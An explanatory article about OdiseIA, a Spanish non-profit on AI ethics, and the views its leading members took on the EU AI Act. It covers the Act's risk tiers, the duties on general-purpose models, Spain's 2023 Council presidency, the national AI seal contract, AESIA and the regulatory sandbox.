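# OdiseIA's positions on the EU AI Act

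## What is OdiseIA, and who spoke for it on the AI Act?

OdiseIA, the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence, is a Spanish non-profit association that promotes the responsible use of AI. It began in Madrid in September 2019. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in April 2021, and the law was adopted in 2024. Between those dates, several of OdiseIA's leading members commented publicly on the draft, and some also worked with the Spanish government on putting it into practice. Nearly all of these members also taught at universities, ran AI programmes in large companies or advised public bodies, so it often takes some work to establish in which capacity they were speaking.

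### The association

OdiseIA launched publicly on 17 September 2019 at Google Campus, a centre for start-ups in Madrid. Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation, described it as an independent non-profit association of companies, universities, institutions and individuals. The foundation's director, Jesús Avezuela, joined OdiseIA's first board, whose other members included a journalist, an air force colonel who specialised in cybersecurity, a professor of computer science and a former IBM engineer. Francisco Polo, then Spain's secretary of state for digital policy, attended the launch, as did a senior official from the science ministry.

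It is slightly unclear how independent the association was at the start. Punt TIC, a Catalan public network of digital centres, carried an undated crowdfunding appeal for donations that would allow OdiseIA to *become* an independent association. The organisers may have meant financial independence, since the account of the launch already uses the word "independent".

OdiseIA's founders liked AI and wanted it used more. Idoia Salazar, who became president, wrote in an essay for Fundación Pablo VI that the association was founded because people needed practical awareness of AI's social and ethical effects. She argued that generalities seldom help, because each use in each setting raises its own questions. She expected the public to welcome AI more readily if they saw companies using it responsibly, and she thought talk of machines replacing people would only delay the benefits. The association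 would also advise and teach. It was not a campaign group trying to hold the technology back, and its members' later statements about the law are easier to understand with that in mind.

OdiseIA had more than 150 experts, according to Fundación Pablo VI, by the time it signed a research and training agreement with CEU San Pablo University, where Salazar teaches. Its institutional partners included the consultancy PwC, a mutual insurance society for lawyers and the professional college of Spain's registrars. The law firm act legal (2025) joined them in March 2025, two years after opening an AI law practice. Telefónica, Spain's largest telecoms company, was close to OdiseIA from the beginning. One of OdiseIA's co-founders worked there, and Telefónica (2020) announced prizes for socially useful AI projects jointly with OdiseIA and a business magazine.

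These organisations have different interests in an AI law. A demanding law brings clients to consultancies and law firms that sell compliance advice, while a telecoms company has to comply with it. The list of partners is therefore a reason to ask who benefits from a given statement, but we can't infer one shared OdiseIA position on the AI Act from it.

### Three people with several posts each

**Idoia Salazar** is a professor at CEU San Pablo University who specialises in the ethics and regulation of AI. According to her World Economic Forum profile, she was also working with the Spanish government on its regulatory sandbox (a supervised programme in which companies try out legal requirements on real systems), a national AI seal, and the design of AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence. Her MIT Sloan Management Review profile also lists her work on the sandbox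 and on Spain's AI certification scheme. This work is relevant to her comments on the Act because she was helping to set up some of the bodies and programmes that would apply it in Spain.

The World Economic Forum profile and madri+d's *Idoia Salazar García*, a speaker page for a 2023 event, also list Salazar as a member of the expert team of the European Parliament's AI observatory. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so these pages are decent evidence of how she presented herself but weaker evidence of how much she influenced the Parliament's work on the law.

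**Richard Benjamins** co-founded OdiseIA while he was a senior AI executive at Telefónica. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Richard Benjamins* gives his title there as chief AI and data strategist, and lists him as an external expert to the same parliamentary observatory. He had previously been group chief data officer at the insurer AXA. He stayed at Telefónica until March 2024, most recently as chief responsible AI officer, according to DES's conference biography, *Richard Benjamins*. So for almost all of the time the EU was negotiating the AI Act, he worked for a company that the Act would affect. He had left by the time he discussed the law with the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in Wharton's *Dr. Richard Benjamins discusses Telefónica's journey towards responsible AI*. By June 2025 he was chief executive of OdiseIA.

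He and Salazar are also co-chief executives of Raight.ai, which Salazar co-founded. *RAIGHT AI* (2025), an entry in the AI project directory of IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices, describes the company's platform for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of organisations' AI systems. The platform draws on the AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Its target sectors include healthcare, finance and public administration, and the entry lists customers and funding among the company's needs.

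This is a direct commercial interest in companies taking the Act seriously. The directory entry gives no founding date for the company, so it doesn't show whether that interest existed when Salazar and Benjamins made their 2021 statements. Salazar's World Economic Forum profile lists both her work on the government sandbox and her job at Raight.ai in the present tense, which suggests some overlap, although people often add new jobs to a profile without deleting old ones.

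**Lorenzo Cotino Hueso** is the lawyer of the group. He is a professor of constitutional law at the University of Valencia and was a substitute judge on the regional high court for nineteen years. The Universitat de València's *Reseñas de Lorenzo Cotino Hueso*, a set of short biographies from 2022, lists him as head of OdiseIA's privacy area and coordinator of its work on regulation. UNIR's *Lorenzo Cotino Hueso*, a teaching profile, dates the privacy post from 2020. Cotino put both his university and OdiseIA affiliations on his work. For example, the Universitat de València's *Ética de la inteligencia artificial y la Recomendación de 2021*, a video course on UNESCO's principles for AI, lists both affiliations for him and for a younger colleague.

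Cotino later became a regulator. On 19 February 2025 he appeared before the justice committee of the Congreso de los Diputados (2025), the lower house of Spain's parliament, as the government's candidate to lead the Spanish data protection authority. He told the deputies that he had worked on AI for more than seven years with SEDIA, the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, trying to put the regulation into effect. Those years must include earlier AI work, since the Commission had proposed the regulation less than four years before. He also mentioned nine years of consultancy on data protection, big data and AI, and projects he ran in what he called the most important association on AI's impact. He didn't name the association, but he almost certainly meant OdiseIA.

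BOE's *Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero* (2025), published in the official gazette, appointed him six days later. He was still signing notices there as the authority's president on 5 August 2026 (BOE, 2026). At the hearing, Cotino predicted that his authority would probably also end up supervising some uses of AI under the Act, such as facial recognition and systems for the police and border control. But he wrote about the draft law between 2021 and 2024 as an academic with an advisory role at the ministry, so those writings should not be read as the data protection authority's position.

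### Whose statement is it?

One remark by Benjamins shows how hard it can be to tell in which capacity he was speaking. Answering a question for MIT Sloan Management Review's panel on responsible AI, he gave his personal opinion that AI is neither responsible nor irresponsible in itself, and that everything depends on how people use it. His profile on that page lists both Telefónica and OdiseIA. *Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), Telefónica's policy paper on AI regulation, later used a nearly identical sentence to support the company's position, introducing Benjamins by his Telefónica title and his seat on the MIT panel.

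Telefónica also proposed ranking uses of AI by the severity of the possible harm, its likelihood and the number of people affected. Benjamins named the same criteria on the panel when he described what a company should ask about its own systems. But Telefónica also wanted lawmakers to treat the use of AI to manage telecoms networks as low risk, which Benjamins did not ask for on the panel. The company argued that this use does not affect people's rights, health or safety, and that extra rules would raise costs and discourage investment. This was an operator's request about its own business, and it would be wrong to attribute it to OdiseIA because a co-founder worked for the operator.

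Board members also voiced their own opinions. Fundación Pablo VI reported that when OdiseIA presented its programme for 2020, board member Avezuela told the audience that the state cannot give up regulating technology. Everyone there may well have agreed with him, but nothing indicates that the association had adopted the view.

From here on, a statement belongs to whoever issued it:

- An article, interview or talk expresses the view of the person who signed or gave it, even if OdiseIA's name stands in the byline.
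- A paper that an employer published expresses the employer's position, including where it quotes a member of OdiseIA.
- OdiseIA itself holds a position only if it published the text in its own name, or if an officer expressly spoke for it. Salazar did so in the 2020 prize announcement, where Telefónica introduced her as the association's president and representative.

Salazar's statements are harder to attribute, because she is identified as OdiseIA's president nearly everywhere. The title alone does not make her opinions the association's. But she is a founder who has argued for a certain approach during years as president, so her statements are a fair indication of where the association leans and deserve more weight on that question than an ordinary member's.

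### The AI Act in brief

The Commission published its draft, the *Propuesta de Reglamento del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (Comisión Europea, 2021), on 21 April 2021. It had issued a preparatory policy paper in February 2020, and EU leaders had asked for a clear definition of which uses of AI count as high-risk. The Commission set out to protect safety and fundamental rights while giving companies enough legal certainty to invest, and it promised to impose only the minimum requirements that the risks called for. Such a proposal becomes law once the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on the same text. The Parliament settled its position on 14 June 2023, a little over two weeks before Spain took over the chair of the Council. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and both institutions adopted the law in 2024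 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

The text changed a good deal between the 2021 proposal and the final Act. Most importantly, the final Act added separate rules for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. Comments from the summer of 2021 and the end of 2023 therefore concern noticeably different versions of the law, and the date of each statement matters almost as much as its author.

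What stayed constant was the sorting of AI by risk. The tiers look like this, with examples that mostly follow the chart in Telefónica's paper:

| Tier | Everyday example | What the law requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | An authority scores citizens on their behaviour and treats those with low scores worse | Nobody may do this |
| High-risk systems | Software that ranks job applicants | Requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight, plus a check before the system goes on sale |
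| Systems with transparency duties | A customer-service chatbot | People must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
| All the rest | A spam filter | No specific duties; companies may sign up to voluntary codes |

The check before sale, called a conformity assessment, establishes whether a system meets the requirements. Depending on the system, either the company that built it or an outside body does the check. The tiers also overlap a little. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants has to meet the high-risk requirements and also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine.

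The Act also gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. If a software firm sells a program for ranking job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems fall on the provider, while the deployer has to follow the instructions and keep a competent person in charge of the system. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and then uses it is both provider and deployer.

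The 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user", and members of OdiseIA who commented on the draft often did too. On the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, for instance, Benjamins spoke of the separate responsibilities of providers and users. In this terminology, the supermarket chain is the user, and the person applying for the cashier's job, whom the law is supposed to protect, is neither a provider nor a user.

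## What did its members say about sorting AI by risk?

The earliest known response to the draft from OdiseIA's leading members is an article published in *Diario La Ley*, a Spanish legal newspaper, on 2 July 2021, ten weeks after the Commission published the draft. Cotino, Salazar, Benjamins and three co-authors (Castillo, Cumbreras and Esteban) called it a constructive critical analysis of the proposed regulation. Loza Corera (2025), in *Análisis de la propuesta de Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial*, cites the article under the six authors' names without listing an institution, so it appears to represent their views and not OdiseIA's. The citation doesn't show what the six accepted in the draft or wanted changed. The title suggests only that they had objections and broadly wanted the law to work.

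The Commission also invited public comments that summer. EDRi (2021), a network of European digital rights organisations, responded on 3 August and asked for changes to align the draft with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. OdiseIA has no known submission, although only the Commission's register of responses could confirm whether it sent one. The evidence for its members' views on sorting AI by risk therefore comes from what individuals wrote and said, mainly Cotino and Benjamins.

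### Cotino on the law's categories

Cotino's *Desentrañando el Reglamento de inteligencia artificial de la Unión Europea* (2024) is a full guide to the finished Act. It lists his affiliations with both his university and OdiseIA. Most of it explains the law, with his criticisms scattered throughout.

In his chapter for Casas Baamonde and Pérez del Prado's *Derecho y tecnologías* (2025), he argued that the law should encourage innovation in AI as well as guide and contain it. He thought people might come to have something like a right to AI, as happened with internet access. But he also compared AI and facial recognition to bursts of gunfire aimed at fundamental rights, and he counted 21 such rights that the Act's preamble lists as potentially affected by high-risk systems.

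Someone who holds both views has good reason to favor a law that concentrates on the dangerous cases. Cotino Hueso described the Act's method as prevention, in which developers build compliance into a system from the design stage. The EU took this method largely from its product safety law, which covers lifts, toys and machinery. He said lawyers in general don't know this area well.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under EU product law. Or it can serve one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as selecting staff or controlling borders. Cotino counted up to 25 of these purposes. The Commission can add to the list or shorten it. Systems that do only minor work within a listed purpose can be exempt.

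His main complaint about the sorting was that prohibited and high-risk systems were hard to tell apart, especially in policing. Many systems that escape a ban through an exception become high-risk instead. For example, the Act bans software that predicts, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, but it allows software that helps officers assess a person's involvement in a crime. A police force whose software combines a profile with a few facts from the case would have to work out what "solely" means.

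Facial recognition in public places was one of the most contested cases. In 2022, Cotino published an article on it whose title translates as "better to regulate well than to ban badly", followed in 2023 by a study of how the AI rules overlap with data protection law. The final Act is at least compatible with the article's title. It bans police from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other bodily traits, except for purposes such as finding victims of crime or preventing a terrorist attack. Police who rely on an exception need a prior assessment and an authorisation, and must limit the time, place and people covered. The final text is not a concession to Cotino, because the 2021 proposal had already combined a ban with exceptions. In the 2024 guide, he called the resulting rules very complex and noted that data protection law also applies.

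Cotino reported, and seems to have shared, another criticism, that the law dealt with the makers and users of AI systems but overlooked the people affected by them. The final text partly addressed this by adding, after amendments from the Parliament in June 2023, a right to complain to a supervisory authority and a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. The applicant for the cashier's job can now ask the supermarket what part the ranking software played in rejecting her.

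Cotino Hueso thought these rights weaker than the Parliament had wanted. The authority may take a complaint into account in its later work, which gives the person less than the equivalent right under data protection law, and the right to an explanation covers only some high-risk systems. He cited another legal scholar, López-Tarruella, who considered the provisions closer to good intentions than to concrete measures. (The guide is slightly inconsistent here. Its main text has affected people going unmentioned in the Act, while a footnote correctly includes them in its scope.)

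He also criticised how Spain had arranged enforcement. The Act requires national supervisors to be independent, and Cotino doubted that AESIA's legal form allowed this. Spain had set AESIA up as an ordinary public body rather than an independent agency, and its management answers to its chair, the secretary of state who heads SEDIA. Cotino had worked with SEDIA himself, and listed agreements with it among the research projects behind the guide. The EU negotiators could not have addressed his criticism, because the flaw he saw was in Spanish law.

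### Benjamins: the risk is in the use

Benjamins discussed the subject from a company's perspective. When the MIT Sloan Management Review panel asked its members whether most corporate programmes for responsible AI were unprepared for the risks of new generative tools, he disagreed. He said a good programme assesses an AI system in a particular setting and for a specific use, so it can treat a generative model like any other AI. If a company used the same model for several things, the programme would assess it for each use. His examples were running a medical chatbot, answering questions about how to access public services, and filling in forms automatically. He thought that assessing the technology alone, with no use in mind, would always be too restrictive or too permissive.

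He was talking about company programmes and did not sort the three uses into the Act's tiers. The following is an application of the final Act, *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2024), to his example. It is neither his own analysis nor an official ruling, and it takes the law as adopted, before the 2026 amendments:

- The medical chatbot is probably high-risk if its purpose is to suggest a diagnosis or a treatment. Article 6 makes a system high-risk if it falls under one of the product laws in Annex I and that law requires an outside check. Annex I includes the EU's medical device law, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs such a check. A chatbot that ranks emergency patients by urgency is high-risk anyway, because Annex III names that purpose. But a chatbot that only explains how to prepare for a blood test is probably not a medical device. Its provider would mainly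 have to tell people that they are talking to a machine, as Article 50 requires.
- The public-services chatbot also falls under Article 50, as long as it answers general questions such as which documents an applicant needs. Annex III covers systems with which authorities assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. The chatbot would therefore become high-risk if the benefits office used it to decide who qualifies.
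- The form-filler will usually have few duties or none. Even inside a benefits office, Article 6 exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as copying an address from one document to another, provided it doesn't profile people. A provider that relies on this exemption for a purpose listed in Annex III has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. If the software starts to guess an applicant's income from other details, the exemption becomes hard to defend.

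Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that other software can detect. This could apply to both chatbots, but the form-filler may be exempt because the requirement doesn't cover tools that barely change what people put into them.

So one model can fall into different tiers, as Benjamins's argument implies, and its tier can change even within a single use. Cotino Hueso explained that whoever modifies a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk has in effect created a new high-risk system and takes on the duties that go with it. A start-up that turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool, for example, can't leave those duties to the original developer.

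Sorting AI by its use has two problems, however. If the public-services chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she has no right to a pension and she never applies, she loses as much as if an official had wrongly refused her. Yet the chatbot may well stay in the light tier, because the authority never meant it to assess anyone's eligibility. The tier also depends largely on the purpose the provider intended, and people don't always keep to that purpose.

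The other problem is that a general assistant has no single use. The same person may ask it about a rash, a housing benefit and a tax form. Benjamins's example works best when a company has built the model into a product with a fixed purpose.

### Duties on the model itself

Negotiators added the rules for general-purpose AI models late, after ChatGPT appeared, and Cotino Hueso called the outcome a hybrid of lighter and stricter approaches. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. These duties apply whether customers use the model for diagnosis or paperwork.

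Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The Commission can also designate models. The computing threshold does not depend on how a model is used, so on this point the law departs from a purely use-based approach.

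The best argument for judging AI by its use is that a rule for the model has to be equally strict for everything built on it. A rule strict enough for diagnosis would burden a form-filling tool for almost no benefit, while a milder rule wouldn't protect patients enough.

The best argument for duties tied to the model is that some problems arise before anyone has chosen a use, and often only the developer can find or fix them. A hospital that builds a chatbot on another company's model can test the chatbot's answers, but it can't inspect the training data or stop someone from stealing the model from the developer's servers. A defect in the model may also reach every product built on it.

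These two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Most of the duties on ordinary models are to supply information, which companies that build products on the models need to assess their own uses. Benjamins should have welcomed that. On the same panel, he strongly agreed that a company's programme should cover AI tools from other suppliers. He compared them to the carbon emissions of a company's suppliers and customers, which are usually larger than its own. His advice is difficult to follow if the model's supplier discloses nothing.

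The systemic-risk duties are harder to reconcile with his view, because they require an evaluation of the model before anyone knows all its uses. Benjamins said that an adequate assessment in isolation was impossible, which seems too strong. Testers can find out whether a model gives workable instructions for a cyberattack without knowing which products will contain it, although they can't establish in the same way whether it is fit to advise patients. The Act assesses both models and their uses, which is more convincing than assessing only one. Still, Benjamins was answering a question about corporate programmes, and nothing in his answer shows that he opposed legal duties on models.

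### Should the rules cover all AI?

CECU, a Spanish federation of consumer organisations, thought the law was wrong to focus on high-risk systems. In *Inteligencia artificial (IA) Propuesta de regulación de la Unión Europea (UE)* (2022), it supported sorting AI by risk but wanted binding rules in every tier. It drew on a 2021 paper by BEUC, the European consumer organisation. CECU argued that the draft relied on voluntary codes for most of the AI that consumers meet every day, including virtual assistants, connected toys and the recommendation systems that choose what people see on social media.

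CECU wanted all AI to respect principles such as transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, and to make those principles rights that people could enforce. Under its proposal, every provider would have to assess its system's risk before launch and regularly afterwards. The assessment would cover foreseeable uses as well as the intended one, and economic and social harm as well as harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. CECU also expected the high-risk list to go out of date, because the draft let the Commission add uses only within the areas already on it.

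The final Act met some of its requests:

| What CECU asked for | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Binding principles for all AI | No. Systems outside the regulated categories have only voluntary codes |
| A ban on social scoring by companies as well as authorities | Yes |
| A complete ban on real-time biometric identification, for companies too | No. The ban covers only the police, with exceptions |
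| A ban on emotion recognition, except for health or research | Partly. The ban covers workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Insurance pricing on the high-risk list | Partly. The list includes life and health insurance |
| Outside checks as the rule for high-risk systems | No. Most providers of Annex III systems check their own |
| Rights to complain and to receive an explanation | Partly, in the limited form that Cotino criticised |
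| Collective legal action by consumer organisations | Yes. The Act amended the EU directive on such actions |

CECU can't take the credit for these changes, since BEUC and others had asked for many of them too. The table shows that the negotiators extended several bans and lists but declined to impose general principles on all AI.

One reason to stop there is cost, since CECU's plan would require the maker of a spam filter to carry out regular risk assessments. Another is that other laws still apply, as Cotino Hueso pointed out about systems with no duties under the Act, giving data protection law as an example. CECU had already replied that the right to challenge an algorithm's decision should not depend on whether the system processes personal data. The case of the widow with the misleading chatbot supports CECU's side, because its plan would have required the provider to monitor the chatbot's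 performance and would have given her a complaints procedure even though the chatbot was not high-risk.

Cotino had some sympathy for this position. In the 2024 guide, he praised the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a separate treaty adopted that year, because it isn't restricted to high-risk systems. He also valued it for turning ethical principles into legal ones and for giving affected people safeguards before independent authorities. He thought the convention could complement the Act, but did not call for the Act itself to cover all AI in the same way.

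Telefónica wanted less regulation than CECU did. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the English version of its policy paper, it asked that "regulation focuses on the use of AI, not the technology". It wanted rules set in advance only for high risks, with self-regulation wherever possible for the rest. It argued that companies could adapt faster than legislators and that self-regulation would be cheaper for uses that were not high-risk. It also claimed that self-regulation would never weaken the protection of people's rights, health and safety.

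The first part of this closely resembles what Benjamins said on the panel, but the call for self-regulation came from the company, not from him or OdiseIA. His panel answers also give a reason to doubt the company's claim about self-regulation. He said that a company with a mature programme would probably act on the failures it found, but that there was no guarantee, especially if a failure was good for its business model.

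## What part did it play during Spain's EU Council presidency in 2023?

Spain chaired the Council of the EU from July to December 2023, while negotiators were settling the final shape of the AI Act. OdiseIA is not known to have taken part in those negotiations, but three weeks into the presidency, it and the consultancy Deloitte won a government contract to develop a national AI seal. Salazar's biography also says she took part in two other Spanish preparations for the law, the regulatory sandbox and the design of AESIA, but the official documents offer much less support for those claims.

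### The negotiations

The country that chairs the Council negotiates with the Parliament for all the member states. In May, Spain told the other governments that AI would be one of its main objectives (Council of the European Union, *Work programme of the incoming Presidency*, 2023). The talks opened on 14 June, and DigitalES (2023), a trade association of Spanish technology companies, listed the next two rounds for 18 July and 26 September. Carme Artigas, who headed SEDIA, led the negotiations for the Council.

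Two disputes took up much of the autumn. The Parliament wanted to ban real-time facial recognition in public places outright, while the governments wanted exceptions for the police. The Parliament also wanted binding duties for the developers of general-purpose models. DigitalES reported that these included registration in an EU database before launch. France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December after 36 hours of talks, according to Estrella Dura, the website of the Spanish Socialists in the European Parliament. The deal included exceptions for the police and binding duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

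### What OdiseIA said at the time

There are no known public statements by OdiseIA or Salazar about the negotiations from those six months, and no known OdiseIA events about them. Associations like OdiseIA do much of their communication at conferences and on social media, so it may have made statements that are missing from the surviving record.

Salazar's essay in Innovaspain's *Anuario de la Innovación en España*, a yearbook on innovation, could pass for a contribution from 2023, but it is later. She mentions that the EU approved the Act in August 2024. (That is when it entered into force. The final text dates from June.)

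The essay supports the law. Salazar wrote that more and more people wanted tougher rules than ethics alone, which she called sometimes lax. Her main worries were biased systems, for example in hiring and credit, and unclear responsibility when a system causes an accident. She thought too much regulation could stifle innovation and too little could leave people unprotected, and she wanted rules that adapt as the technology changes. Like Benjamins, she preferred to regulate particular uses, because she thought rules on the technology itself would cause problems for European industry.

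All this explains a finished law, so it isn't evidence of what she wanted from the negotiators in 2023. She credited the Act to regulators, companies, AI experts and civil society in general, and did not claim a share for OdiseIA.

There is no evidence that OdiseIA contributed to the Council's text. The Council had adopted its position in December 2022, so an outside group would have had to influence the compromises that followed. OdiseIA probably had enough access to try, since Artigas's secretariat belonged to the ministry that awarded the seal contract. Private advice often leaves no trace, but the contract doesn't show that OdiseIA influenced the law.

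The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a Spanish-speaking group that works on global catastrophic risks, documented its efforts much better. Its early 2024 *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act* linked to three of its papers, including a position paper on the negotiations, and said the group had supplied information for the rule that uses criteria such as training computation to determine which duties apply to a model. This influence is also self-reported, but readers can at least compare the papers with the final Act.

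### The seal

The ministry of economic affairs and digital transformation invited bids for the seal in January 2023. The contract was to run for up to 30 months and end before 31 December 2025, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Anuncio de licitación* (2023). The ministry received two bids and on 20 July chose the cheaper, at €1,644,628, from a joint venture of Deloitte and OdiseIA, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's award notice, *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023). The notice also shows that EU funds financed the project, but not how the two partners divided the work or the money.

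The firmest evidence of OdiseIA's role in 2023 is that the association itself was a paid contractor, which matters more here than any member's biography. It also had a stake in AI certification while the EU was still negotiating the rules. The contract might help explain OdiseIA's public silence, since contractors rarely comment on a client's negotiations, but that is a guess.

The second part of the same tender covered two plans, one to protect vulnerable groups and one to raise public awareness and trust. The technology company NTT Data won it for €1,074,050, according to *Servicios para el desarrollo de planes de impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), a notice in TED, the EU's procurement journal. The tender's title also mentions studies of "environments for experimenting with AI systems", but neither part is named after them, so the seal contract may have included some work on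 the sandbox. The tender's technical specifications should show whether it did.

### AESIA and the claims in Salazar's biography

The seal was meant to be useful to AESIA. The draft Act required each country to choose a supervisory authority, and Spain decided to create one early. Parliament authorised the agency in laws of 2021 and 2022, and the government approved its statute on 22 August 2023, in the second month of the presidency. Until the EU rules applied, AESIA was to supervise companies that volunteered, using seals of quality and responsibility, according to the preamble to *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023). It is unclear whether any company received such a seal.

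In December, the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2023) reported the appointment of AESIA's governing council, chaired by Artigas. She was therefore leading the Council's negotiations, the secretariat behind the sandbox and the new supervisor at about the same time. Under the AI bill of May 2026, AESIA would be the main supervisor of high-risk systems outside product law, such as those used in employment and education. It would share the work with the data protection authority and the judiciary's governing body (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

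The official documents support the three claims in Salazar's World Economic Forum profile to very different degrees:

| Work listed in the profile | What official documents show |
| --- | --- |
| National AI seal | OdiseIA held the contract jointly with Deloitte. The notices don't name Salazar |
| Sandbox | She was not one of its 40 appointed expert advisers. The seal contract may have covered related studies |
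| Design of AESIA | No known document gives her or OdiseIA a role. This is self-description |

Her claim about the seal is credible, because the president of an association would normally be involved in a contract of that size. Her other two claims could also be true, since ministries often consult people informally and a decree would not normally name them. But without a document, there is no way to tell whether she attended a few meetings or did months of work.

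The list of advisers comes from a June 2025 resolution by the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública. The advisers were unpaid, had to be independent of the participating companies and signed confidentiality agreements. Benjamins and Cotino are not on the list either. Cotino could hardly have been an adviser by then, because he was running the data protection authority, which took part as a supervisor. The resolution doesn't give the advisers' affiliations, so other members of OdiseIA may be among the forty.

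### How the sandbox worked

Spain and the Commission had presented the project in Brussels in June 2022 (ESMARTCITY, 2022). They wanted to find out how companies could meet the high-risk requirements in practice before they became mandatory. In October 2023, SEDIA opened a pre-registration for interested companies and for experts who wanted to advise them. The pre-registration only measured interest, and ESMARTCITY noted that signing up gave nobody priority in the later selection.

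The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) then provided the legal basis for the sandbox. The Act was not yet final, so the decree used the Council's draft position of November 2022 as its benchmark. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a different text. SEDIA published the first call for applications only on 20 December 2024, when the Act was already in force, and the guides from the sandbox follow the final Act.

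Participants paid no fee, received no payment and still had to comply with existing law. Each application had to include at least one small company or start-up. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas para una inteligencia artificial* (2025) scored applications out of 100, with up to 30 points for social or business impact, 25 for the type of organisations taking part, 20 for innovation and only 5 for the explainability and transparency of the algorithm.

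In April 2025, SEDIA admitted 12 systems and rejected 29, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). The ministry reported 44 applications in its press releases, and the file numbers run to 44 with three missing, so three applications probably dropped out earlier. SEDIA took at most the two best systems in each sector, plus one diagnostic system for variety. Nine of the 29 were rejected because their paperwork didn't show that the system was high-risk. Some of these were probably weak applications, but the rejections suggest that companies also found the Act's categories hard to apply.

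One of the chosen systems, which closely resembles the hiring software discussed earlier, ranks applicants on the job site InfoJobs by how well their CVs fit a vacancy (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas*, 2025). Others screened borrowers, recognised faces in crowds or monitored patients by phone. SEDIA chose none of the five applications filed under education, migration, or law and justice, so the sandbox produced no direct experience in these areas, which include some of the most contested uses of AI.

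The plan was for each system to go through five phases in about a year:

1. The company takes training on the Act's requirements, based on preliminary guides.
2. It checks its system against the requirements and agrees on a plan and timetable for closing the gaps.
3. It changes the system in short rounds of development and testing, with help from the expert advisers.
4. It assesses its own compliance and submits the documentation. AESIA or another body then helps to simulate a conformity assessment.
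5. It draws up a plan for monitoring the system in use and starts to apply it.

The self-assessment had no legal effect outside the sandbox. InfoJobs, for instance, could not present a good result as official approval of its ranking software. Participants who finished received a certificate and an evaluation report.

### What the guides can do

The main product for everyone else was a set of guides, which the government published in December 2025. Two explain the Act in general and thirteen cover technical subjects such as risk management, data and cybersecurity, with checklists for companies, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025). In one of the introductory guides, AESIA (2025) credits the participants, the expert advisers, several potential supervisory authorities and providers of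 "technical assistance". The guide doesn't name these providers, so it's unclear whether Deloitte and OdiseIA were among them.

The guides are not binding, and AESIA states that they neither replace nor develop the law. They fill a gap until the EU has harmonised standards, which will set out in technical detail how to meet the Act's requirements. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Following the Spanish guides creates no such presumption, and AESIA or a court could still find that the company broke the law.

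The Commission's own guidelines also take precedence over the guides, although AESIA's *Resources for using AI* describes the guides as a basis for the Commission's work. A small company can still use the guides to learn what a supervisor is likely to ask for. AESIA would also embarrass itself if it punished a company for carefully following its published advice.

The sandbox closed on 12 June 2026 with diplomas for 11 systems, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which does not explain what happened to the twelfth. AESIA announced it would open further sandboxes under the AI bill. The participants had been preparing for high-risk duties due to apply on 2 August, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July. AESIA had already said it would revise the guides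 once the EU adopted the Omnibus.

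## What did it tell companies about complying?

OdiseIA's main advice to companies is in its *GuIA de buenas prácticas en el uso de la inteligencia artificial ética*, a guide of about 230 pages from February 2022, when the Act was still a draft. OdiseIA published the guide in its own name, so it is better evidence of the association's views than anything its members said in interviews. Benjamins and Salazar also gave their own advice as members of MIT Sloan Management Review's expert panel.

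### Who made GuIA

OdiseIA launched the project online on 27 November 2020, five months before the Commission proposed the Act. Artigas took part for SEDIA, alongside the people responsible for AI ethics at Google, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica. Panorama Audiovisual (2020) described the event as the start of a process to establish concrete measures. After six months of planning, OdiseIA received several technical proposals and chose the one from PwC's Spanish firm, which offered to do the work for free. PwC, Google and Microsoft sponsored the project. Juan Manuel Belloto, the OdiseIA director in charge, wrote that GuIA would have been impossible without Salazar and Benjamins.

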